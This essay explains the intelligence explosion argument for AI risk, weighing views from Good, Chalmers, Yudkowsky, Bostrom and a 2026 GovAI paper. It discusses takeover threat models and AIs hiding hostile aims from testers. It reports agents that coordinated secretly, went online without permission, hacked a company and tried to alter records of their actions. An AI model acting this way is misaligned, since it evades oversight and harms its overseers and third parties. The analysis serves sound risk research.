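# The intelligence explosion argument for AI risk, and the possibility of a future without humans

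## The argument in five steps

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. According to the intelligence explosion argument for AI risk, AI systems learn to do AI research and build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. The newest systems soon become far more capable than humanity, take control of the future, and pursue goals that don't include human survival, which leads to a world without people.

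The idea dates from the 1950s and had little practical importance for decades. It now matters for policy because AI plays a major part in building AI. In September 2026 a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged heads of government to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Their paper, summarised in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, proposes auditors inside the AI companies, a limit on how fast AI's capabilities grow, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. Measures like these may be too mild if the intelligence explosion argument is sound, but if it is badly wrong, they could hold back scientific and industrial breakthroughs that the same researchers expect from AI.

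So it matters whether the conclusion is established, merely plausible, or too weak to act on. It also matters which conclusion people mean: that an intelligence explosion happens, that AI becomes dominant, or that humans cease to exist. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as though it were evidence for another.

### Good's argument and its proviso

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would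 be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

When the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage at the start of *The Singularity* (2010), the quotation omits the condition and ends with a full stop where Good had a comma. The condition is strange, because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. A machine that was not docile could withhold the method or supply a false one.

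Good nonetheless wanted the machine built soon. The paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". Good allowed that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The case for a short gap between human-level and ultraintelligent machines was also weak. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

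The darker possibilities appear in other texts of the period. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected many of them in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. Good wrote in 1959 that an explosion might bring a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he answered the suggestion that people could simply cut the power by arguing that the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also considered a future in which humans become "redundant and ultimately extinct".

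### The five steps

Put in order, these pieces make a chain of five premises.

1. Automation: AI comes to do AI research as well as people do.
2. Explosion: the feedback carries AI far past human ability in a short time.
3. Dominance: the resulting system or systems can decide what happens in the world.
4. Misaligned aims: their aims do not include human survival.
5. No humans left: acting on those aims, they leave no humans.

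Each step adds a claim that does not follow from the earlier ones, so a person can consistently accept the steps up to any point without accepting the next.

The automation step requires an AI system that can find new methods, run experiments and judge the results about as well as professional researchers. It need not be good at other work, such as writing novels or running a hospital. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Someone could share that estimate and still doubt all the later steps. A laboratory with a million artificial researchers might find that discoveries get harder as fast as its workforce grows, or that a shortage of computing power limits its progress.

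The explosion step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. Whether this leads to an explosion depends a good deal on the returns ratio, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient does twice as much of it on the same computers. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much new research as the last. If r is above 1, the speed of research more than doubles with each doubling of effort, so the next one comes sooner and progress accelerates on its own. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

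The pace also depends on the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the mathematical reason. If the generation time stays fixed, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however fast the improvements grow. If it shrinks towards zero, even improvements of a constant size can make progress infinite in a finite time. Chalmers quotes an old calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-founder of MIRI, as an illustration. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, and that the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.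 Infinitely many doublings are physically impossible, but an explosion requires only enough rounds in a short time, before any limit stops progress, to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Dominance means having enough power that nobody else can prevent or reverse one's decisions (some writers call this a decisive strategic advantage). A superintelligent AI may need money, factories, access and time to achieve it, and people or rival machines may resist. Good (1962) thought it desirable to eventually have only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. The dominant party does not have to be an AI. GovAI warns that an explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one and erode the checks and balances within and between states, even if the AI does exactly what its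 owners tell it.

An AI is misaligned if its aims differ in important ways from those its makers intended. The fourth step requires a narrower kind of misalignment, in which the AI need not hate people, but human survival is missing from its aims or counts for so little that it never affects a decision. Some badly misaligned AIs would not meet this condition. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which is on Muehlhauser's list, machines are directed to serve people and guard them from harm. They aim to keep people alive, but they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

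Even then, a dominant AI that was indifferent to people might leave them alone if it gained nothing by getting rid of them. The last step therefore needs a reason why the AI's pursuit of its aims would lead to the disappearance of humans, for instance that people are an obstacle or that the AI's projects use up what people need to live.

The later steps can also come true without the earlier ones. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world", but he expected this to happen over "ages", without an intelligence explosion. Refuting the explosion step would therefore rule out only one of the ways to reach a world without humans.

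### What the formal versions cover

Chalmers gave the argument its most exact form, which uses three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, a conclusion that stops well short of human extinction. Chalmers qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters", meaning that they hold unless disasters or decisions not to proceed keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others.

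Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The second premise depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer once it has produced a human-level system, whereas ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible.

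The third premise is Good's reasoning turned into a mathematical induction. Take the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, and call the difference between them δ. If every system in the sequence can create a successor that beats it by at least δ, then after enough rounds there is superintelligence. The logic is fine. The weight falls on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. (David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later attacked Chalmers's case for it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024).)

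If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the sequence. Chalmers also considers a case of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, and the total gain never gets much past 21 per cent. Machines build more intelligent machines in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. Logic alone can't establish which case is closer to the real world.

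The percentages assume a scale of intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that the argument could fail on a different scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Another version of the argument does not use the notion of intelligence. It needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. This version suits the automation step, which also starts from skill at one kind of work. The dominance step starts from a capacity that Chalmers lists among those people care about, the capacity to take over the world. He adds that whether any given capacity rises with a self-amplifying one is a substantive question.

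Chalmers's argument covers automation and explosion, though arguably explosion only in a weak form, because its timescales are long. In 2010, Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and cautiously defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. The conclusion would be true even if machines took half a century to climb from human level to superintelligence, which is far slower than making years of progress in months. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, but the formal argument does not establish that the increase would be rapid without a further premise about speed, such as that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Power, aims and survival do not appear in the premises or the conclusion, although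 Chalmers does name an end to the human race as one potential danger of an explosion, and an end to poverty and disease as a potential benefit.

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon covered more of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), which reviews the evidence on three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. This third claim restores Good's proviso about control. But it combines dominance, misaligned aims and the fate of humanity in the words "could destroy", so a reader who doubts it cannot tell which of the three to dispute. Losing everything we value is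 also not quite the same as human extinction, since people might survive into a future that contained nothing worth having.

### Possible, live, likely, inevitable

An outcome is possible if nothing known rules it out. A live possibility also has a known mechanism and some evidence behind it, and is too probable to ignore in deciding what to do. It does not have to be likely, meaning more probable than not. Hinton once suggested a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes this figure in setting out MIRI's position. On that estimate extinction is unlikely, but planning as if it could not happen would be reckless.

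An outcome is inevitable if it would happen whatever anyone chose to do. Good comes close to claiming this when he says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Claims about extinction, including some that sound absolute, are usually weaker. Bensinger and colleagues write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They are saying that extinction is likely under that condition, and they also hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

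A person might consistently think automation is likely, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and extinction is barely possible. But the probability that all five steps are true can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step.

### Extinction and disempowerment

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Williamson's guarded and lobotomised people are disempowered but not extinct, and the same would be true of a comfortable, contented population under an AI it could never overrule. Extinction caused by AI would be the most complete form of disempowerment. An AI that answers to nobody and is permanently dominant has disempowered humanity by definition, but whether anyone dies depends on the last two steps.

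Public discussion tends to drop the distinction between disempowerment and extinction. GovAI warns in its summary that superintelligent systems might "irreversibly escape human control and act to marginalize humanity", which describes disempowerment. Kim Beom-su (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, reported that the 22-author paper presents the marginalisation or extinction of humanity as the extreme case. The article's headline mentioned extinction but not marginalisation, and contrasted it with a retort from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, that AI does not run out of control.

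### Four views

Four views of the argument differ over which steps hold. MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone, whether or not it came from an intelligence explosion. The GovAI paper describes an explosion as plausible but not inevitable, and as dangerous enough to call for preparation now. Thorstad and other sceptics think the case for an explosion is too weak to support the conclusions that people draw from it. On the gradual disempowerment view, people could lose control of their future without any explosion, by handing over their work, institutions and culture to AI bit by bit, and might eventually disappear.

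## The view that an intelligence explosion would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding, every human will die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is more cautious. It treats existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) as a plausible default outcome but not a near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought a lot about how quickly AI could improve itself, but their reasons for expecting people to die are mostly separate from their reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion.

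### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the intelligence explosion that Good was sure of as an open problem about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its abilities to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which make it more able. The outcome depends on how much ability it gains in each round to use in the next.

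Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to introduce the problem. Enrico Fermi's team started up the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If all the neutrons had come out immediately and k had been the same, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

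In both a nuclear chain reaction and AI self-improvement, the delay in each round matters as well as the return. An AI improvement that requires a new chip factory is like a neutron released late, while one that requires only better code or rented time on existing computers is like a neutron released immediately. Yudkowsky expects an AI to get very far with the second kind of improvement.

Yudkowsky uses k only to lay out the possibilities, and doesn't claim that an explosion must resemble a reactor. If returns are logarithmic, an AI that invests a million units of work gets back about 14, which adds almost nothing to the original million, so progress fizzles out. If k is just above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, which is roughly the position he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, there is an explosion.

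Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion comes from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much natural selection as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first, and chimpanzees should have had time to nearly catch up. Natural selection is also very inefficient. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Yudkowsky argues that if a blind process of roughly constant power could keep making hominids smarter, an AI whose own intelligence determines how fast it improves should improve at an accelerating rate. An AI too weak to make useful changes to itself would get stuck, but he expects only a narrow range of ability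 between that and rapid self-improvement.

Human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which also suggests that extra thinking was valuable. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, more efficient neural algorithms should have led to smaller brains that did the same work for less food.

The weakness in this evidence is that fossils record how much time passed, not how strong selection was. Selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominids began competing with their brains, so steady progress over time could hide diminishing returns to selection. Yudkowsky answers that a mutation's chance of spreading is only about twice the advantage it gives, so evolution would have nearly stopped if the advantages had become tiny. That is a decent answer, but the advantage is measured in offspring, and he concedes that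 sexual selection may have inflated the reward for being slightly smarter. People could also only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was. None of this directly measures whether AI research gets harder as it advances.

In the paper's scenario, an AI solves the problem of predicting protein structures after it has greatly improved itself. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that did not improve itself, largely solved the problem in 2020.

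### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the question of speed into a single formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort that a given improvement takes. Suppose a laboratory applies 10 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 5 units. The system gains 2 points a year. If a new technique reduces the effort needed per point to 2 units, the system gains 5 points a year from the same effort.

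Growth can speed up much more once most of the optimisation power comes from the AI itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. Suppose that after the crossover, optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, and that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year. How fast intelligence grows after that depends on recalcitrance.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First four doublings take | Ten doublings take |
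| --- | --- | --- |
| doubles | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years | 1,023 years |
| stays the same | 1 year each | 10 years |
| halves | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months | just under 2 years |

Ten doublings are a gain of about a thousandfold. The AI does all the work in every row, but the doublings keep speeding up only when recalcitrance falls.

The formula is close to a definition, because recalcitrance means effort per unit of improvement, and dividing effort by it has to give the improvement. The formula can't be used to predict anything until someone finds out how high recalcitrance is. Bostrom offered reasons why it might be low around the human level. For example, an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb a library very quickly, and there might be plenty of spare computers for it to run on. These are reasons to expect a burst of progress, but they don't show that recalcitrance would keep falling,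 since spare computers run out.

Neither writer thinks that speed alone would kill anyone. Yudkowsky says in the 2013 paper that a fast takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing", and that people should be able, with great difficulty, to build an AI with aims they choose. Speed matters because people would have little time to react, so the aims of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine the future. Bostrom adds two premises to argue for catastrophe: that a very intelligent system could have almost any final aim (a later section tests this claim), and that almost any final aim gives it a reason to acquire resources.

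### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "grown, not crafted". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) follows their argument closely before disputing it.

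Training an AI to succeed also produces something that works like wanting. A chess program protects its queen and exploits its opponent's mistakes because that behaviour wins games, whether or not the program feels anything. Companies are trying to build AI agents that pursue goals over long tasks, since such agents would be useful and profitable. According to the book, the companies will get systems with persistent goals but won't be able to choose those goals.

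Training rewards behaviour, and many different inner drives can produce the same behaviour. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels as an example. Evolution selected for squirrels that passed on their genes, but it gave them an instinct to hoard nuts rather than the ability to plan for reproduction, because the instinct was much easier to find by trial and error. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers, likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. A drive that serves the designers' purpose during training can stop serving it in new conditions, much as the human appetite for sugar and fat once helped people survive but can harm them now that supermarkets make both easy to get.

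Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, inspect the results, invent tricky test cases and change course. AI companies can do all of this. The comparison between evolution and AI training shows that selecting for an outcome doesn't necessarily create a mind that cares about that outcome, but it is weak evidence about how often supervised training will go wrong.

Soares argued on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that strange aims would be fatal because, if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013: "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a critical review, adds that people are a threat to the AI because they might switch it off. The book's fictional AI, Sable, starts a pandemic and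 later covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

The argument therefore depends on an AI using so many resources that too little is left for people to live on. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is by far the most likely case. They say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the supplement, that they discuss stranger outcomes mainly to explain why those outcomes are unlikely and why most of them would still be catastrophic.

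An intelligence explosion plays a smaller part in this argument than one might expect. Huntington (2026), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Family Medicine*, explains the book's forecast by saying that people will use AI to develop more advanced AI. That is one way to reach superintelligence, but the argument about aims and resources would apply just as well to a superintelligence that took decades to build.

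### Only one try

Engineers usually learn to build something by watching early versions fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers can't learn to build superintelligence this way, and their confidence depends on this point more than on any other. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, divides AI development at the moment when AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Researchers have to test their methods before that moment, because a failed test afterwards would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The methods must then work in conditions where researchers could never test them.

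The page compares this to testing how a colleague, Bob, would behave as a dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it has a chance to take over, but an AI they can fool is weaker than the one they are worried about.

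In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) supports the argument with cases from engineering. NASA understood the physics of the Mars Observer probe and had flown earlier probes, but lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky also argues that a plan for correcting mistakes can itself contain the fatal mistake. The Viking 1 lander could receive software repairs by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and no later repair could reach it.

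Having only one try doesn't always make failure likely, though. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try. The drinker couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained deadly poison, but that is too improbable to be a problem. So the single-attempt argument also needs the premise that methods that worked on weaker AI will probably fail on AI that could kill everyone. In support of this premise, Yudkowsky argues that researchers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space, and that an AI that could win has a reason to turn on people that a weaker one lacks.

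The main objection, made by the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, is that AI improves continuously and so gives people more than one chance. AI surpasses humans at different skills at different times, and companies give each generation of AI more independence than the last. If AIs were developing hostile aims, Barak would expect increasingly large failures long before any AI could kill everyone. For no such failures to appear, AIs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak accepts that people might explain the failures away, but says humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

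Kraus has a related complaint about the book's story, in which Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this "seriously implausible" in a world where AI has become as capable as Sable. Job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could alarm the public well before AI reached that level and push governments to act. The book's supplement answers that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus thinks would need a book of its own to assess.

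Yudkowsky replies that gradual change doesn't remove the problem. The Mars Observer travelled to Mars gradually and still failed, and the German army entered France in 1940 one battalion after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences. He also denies having said that people can learn nothing from weaker AI. Commenters on the 2026 essay quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had accused him of often confusing that claim with the claim that the first critical try must succeed. Once the two claims are separated, both sides agree that people will learn something from earlier systems, but they disagree about whether it will be enough. One commenter seems right to object that the essay has no argument that could settle how much will carry over. The space probes show that lessons from testing can fail to transfer, but not how often they would fail for AI.

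A commenter on Barak's post gives a more specific reason for worry. If AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably hide hostile aims, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, researchers could study only the AIs that are bad at hiding such aims. What they learned might not apply to the rest. An intelligence explosion would make this worse by leaving researchers very little time.

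Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to discover the right methods would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. He also sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough that a mistake would be irreversible. The supplement's answer is that the break is in what an AI could get away with, which can change even if its abilities grow smoothly. The stakes would change at that point, but it doesn't follow that alignment methods would stop working.

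Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls that confidence premature. The supplement says the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Book Review*, agrees with the thesis but would put "probably" before "dies". Scott Alexander (2025), in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, recalls asking MIRI what it had that other groups lacked and being told "moral clarity". He says that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. A government could consider this without believing the 99.5 per cent figure, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, as Kraus says.

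## The view that an explosion is plausible but not inevitable

In the September 2026 GovAI paper, 22 researchers write that they think automating AI research could soon set off an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They are much less sure of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, but they also want governments to act. Several of them work for the companies they want governments to supervise, though Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. A few days later, according to Dong Jing (2026) of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Hinton posted that the idea of an explosion is old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

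### A year's progress in five weeks

The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

A company can also run many copies of an AI. The authors estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its computers for research, leaving none to serve its customers.

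Millions of researchers would not help much if each improvement were far harder to find than the last, so a lot depends on the returns ratio, r. The paper takes its values from Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. It then uses a standard model from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

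Here A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ measures how strongly the pace of research responds to the size of the workforce, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. The returns ratio is λ divided by β.

Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. Each doubling of A therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

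The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that neither computing power nor data runs short, and that r stays the same while the software becomes several hundred times better. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of artificial researchers first start work.

The inputs are uncertain, though. The 90 per cent credible intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could well be below 1 in two of them. If r were 0.73 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 21 per cent longer than the one before, and the nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

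The λ estimate of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Yet the paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, which would tend to put λ below 1. With λ at 1 and β at 1.01, progress would not accelerate at all. This is a reason not to rely on the five-week figure, though it doesn't refute the estimate, since both numbers come from the same data and a lower λ might well go with a lower β.

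The authors also worry that some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, since computing power grew very quickly over the years that the data cover. The true r would then be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, and counting those could raise r.

### What could prevent it

The paper concedes that there are obstacles besides diminishing returns. Experiments need computing power, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage would block an explosion. Training needs data, and text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Companies have partly worked around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from automatic checks of its own attempts, but in biology checking an attempt might require a slow and expensive experiment. Some research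 tasks may also resist automation, and nobody has good data on which ones. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how short the time between generations can get unless companies find ways to keep improving a model without retraining it.

The paper concludes that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence. This claim is modest because the evidence is also consistent with a burst of progress that fades. The paper adds that automation has not yet raised productivity as much as an explosion requires, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

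These are all reasons why people and machines might be unable to produce an explosion. Chalmers also considers why they might not produce one even if they could. His "defeaters" are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back enormously, or people could decide that an explosion would be bad and stop the research. An AI could also be disinclined to produce one.

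The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that "absent defeaters" just means "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the argument would be nearly empty. Chalmers's written version defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that keeps a system from using a capacity it already has. If AI research became too hard for the systems, they would lack the capacity, and a premise of the argument would be false. Chalmers admits that the distinction is sometimes blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity.

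Chalmers also doubts that anything internal to AI can rule out defeaters. So even a perfect measurement of r would not show that an explosion is inevitable, because people might still prevent it.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think there is a roughly even chance that AI research on software would accelerate itself. But they think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, and their argument for this doesn't depend on the software feedback loop.

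The paper starts from the point where AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers, which it describes as fairly likely within a decade or two. In its calculation, total research effort would then have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress as a century would at the recent rate. That figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating work. The number of human researchers grows by only about 4 per cent a year, so nearly all the growth must come from AI.

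In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and there is no feedback loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available for running AI doubles each year. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

Much research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that medicine could stall while mathematics and computer science advanced rapidly, and that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the most useful experiments. To be safe, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a factor of a thousand to spare.

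That allowance is a guess. If progress in a field requires experiments that thinking cannot replace, extra thinking eventually stops helping, and no increase in research effort would be enough. The scenario also requires algorithms to keep improving quickly for ten years. Still, the margin is large, and the argument holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about r. A further explicit condition is that people do not collectively agree to slow down.

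Their conclusion is about technology in general rather than an intelligence explosion. Faster technological progress would still cause some of the same trouble, because people and institutions would not speed up to match. They imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

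### What an explosion might do

The GovAI paper describes three classes of risk, one of which is that society would not keep up with AI. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Attackers may have less of an advantage in computer security, because they and defenders can both work at the speed of software.

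People could also lose control of the AI systems. As they did less of the research themselves, they would have fewer chances to notice faults and less expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt the training of its successors. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents caused no known harm in the real world.

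The remaining class is the erosion of checks on power. A country that expected its rival's small lead to become decisive might threaten or attack the rival before that happened. Within a country, someone trying to seize power normally needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, but would need fewer if AI did their jobs.

The paper mentions extinction only once, citing two earlier publications in support. Nearly all of its own evidence concerns automation and an intelligence explosion. It also allows that the dangers might arrive more slowly than the software, for instance if AI became superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed humans at everything else. Someone could accept the whole paper and still think extinction very unlikely.

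### Acting without proof

Chalmers gave a short version of the precautionary argument in 2010: if there is even a small chance of an explosion, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence the outcome. The GovAI paper goes further, arguing that governments have to prepare beforehand because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. It warns that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." If governments prepare and there is no explosion, they will have spent money and perhaps slowed some useful research, but if they don't prepare and there is one, they may get no chance to correct the mistake.

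One might object that this reasoning would justify acting on any frightening story. If someone warned that aliens would destroy the Earth unless everyone turned off their radio transmitters, the stakes would be enormous and the probability would not be exactly zero, but nobody should turn off a transmitter.

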